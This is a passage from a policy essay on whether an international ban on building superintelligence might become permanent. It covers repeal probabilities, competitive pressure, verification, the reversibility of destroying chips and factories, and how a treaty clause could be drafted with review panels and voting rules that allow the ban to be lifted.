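### When a long ban becomes a permanent one

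Whether a ban is permanent depends heavily on whether people keep reconsidering it. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments review a ban every ten years, with a 10 percent chance of lifting it each time. The chance that it survives ten reviews is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. After fifty reviews it is about half a percent. Such a ban could last for centuries, but it would almost certainly end eventually if humanity survived.

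Now suppose that the chance of lifting it halves after every review, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. The chance that the ban is never lifted is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

Both bans start with a 10 percent chance of repeal at the first review, but the second has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's rule, a delay stopped being worthwhile once its chance of becoming permanent passed about 18 percent. So a supporter of delay who follows maxipok has a strong reason to keep the chance of repeal from falling.

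The most common reason for thinking it won't fall is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry in which many people want to slow down but no company can do so alone without falling behind. Countries have the same problem. As long as each government suspects the others of cheating, it has a reason to keep its own researchers ready, and perhaps to cheat as well.

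This makes a badly enforced ban unlikely to last. But verification is meant to remove the suspicion, and if it succeeds, it also removes the pressure to restart. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Competition is therefore a poor reason to expect a well-enforced ban to end.

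Ord thinks that under a moratorium, companies might stockpile chips and cluster just below the limit, ready to race as soon as the ban ended. The danger would then be a reckless launch after the ban. Alternatively, investors might stop funding a technology that nobody may build, making the ban easier to maintain over time. The danger in that case is that the ban becomes permanent. Limiting the supply of chipmaking equipment, which only a handful of companies produce, would reduce the risk of a reckless launch but increase the risk of permanence.

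*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The first reason would disappear if every country stopped. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would then want an indefinite pause. The request is fair because the other two reasons have different implications. The benefits are a reason not to stop forever, but they would still be available after a twenty-year pause. Only the belief that AI can be safe is a reason not to stop now, and it depends on evidence that Amodei's critics don't think he has provided.

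### What a ban destroys

Supporters of a ban can also reply that people can undo a mistaken ban but might not be able to undo a superintelligence. Stop AI says that "there is no turning off a superintelligence."

Later generations can undo a ban only if they can still build superintelligence, which depends on how governments enforce the ban.

Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bombers and each had to convince the other that it had done so. In his account, workers sawed bombers in half and pulled the pieces apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggests that rivals could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in a similar way.

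A country that deletes a dangerous AI model can train another if it keeps its chip factories, its researchers and their published work. Even destroying all existing models, as Stop AI demands, would therefore be reversible for a while. Closing the few companies that make advanced chipmaking equipment would be much harder to reverse after sixty years, because everyone who knew how to run the machines would have retired or died.

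But if governments preserve the knowledge for later generations, a thief or a future dictator could use it too. One compromise would be to keep it in an archive under joint international guard, which several countries would have to agree to open.

### Writing a ban that people can lift

The 2023 open letter that Sanders's office cites asked AI companies to pause for "at least 6 months", which sets a minimum length but no maximum. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the American government begin with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. A temporary pause may be long enough to draft a better policy, but nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so a pause with a fixed end date could easily end too soon.

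A more durable rule might read as follows:

> No one may build a superintelligent system. Every five years, an independent panel will publish its estimate of the risk that building one would cause human extinction. If the estimate is below 1 percent, the member states must vote within a year, and a two-thirds majority will lift the ban. The inspectors' powers expire after ten years unless the member states renew them separately.

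The 1 percent is only an example, and many people would want a far lower figure. The important features of the condition are that it sets a level of risk that evidence could show has been reached, that somebody has to judge whether it has, and that a favourable judgement forces a decision. The Statement on Superintelligence has none of these features. Few slogans or open letters would have them, but a treaty based on the statement would need them.

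The voting rule for lifting a ban matters as much as the condition for lifting it. Suppose a treaty has twenty member states, each with an independent 90 percent chance of wanting to lift the ban. If the vote must be unanimous, the chance of lifting it is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If a two-thirds majority is enough, the chance is over 99 percent. Real governments influence one another, so the numbers would differ, but a treaty that gives every member a veto could keep the ban in force long after most of the world wanted it to end.

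If the ban expires unless members renew it, a veto has the opposite effect, because a single government could end the ban for everybody by blocking renewal. Reauthorisation clauses like those suggested in *Beyond Existential Risk* would therefore need a majority rule too, and perhaps a short extension when a vote fails, so that an unrelated dispute doesn't let companies start building the next day.

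The treaty would also have to allow research that could lead to its repeal, because otherwise the estimate the panel publishes every five years would not change. Safety researchers might need limited access to powerful systems in a few closely watched laboratories, which carries some risk of an accident or theft. Rejecting that risk altogether in effect means choosing a permanent ban, whatever the treaty says about lifting it.

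A ban would probably show signs of becoming permanent long before anyone announced that it was. Governments might postpone the reviews or appoint only panel members who had already made up their minds, as Stop AI would. They might lower the acceptable risk whenever researchers got close to meeting it, extend the ban to neighbouring fields without a new argument, or punish people for proposing repeal. A single missed review would mean little, but several of these changes over a few decades would be good evidence that the chance of repeal was falling.

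A decline in how many people want superintelligence is harder to interpret. People may have considered it carefully and decided against it, or they may have grown up hearing only the case against it. It would help to know whether schools still taught the arguments for building it and newspapers still printed them.

Governments could also ask engineers at each review how long it would take to build a superintelligence if the ban ended that day. If the estimate rose from two years to fifty, the ban would have become much harder to cheat on, and anyone who voted to lift it would probably not live to see a superintelligence built.
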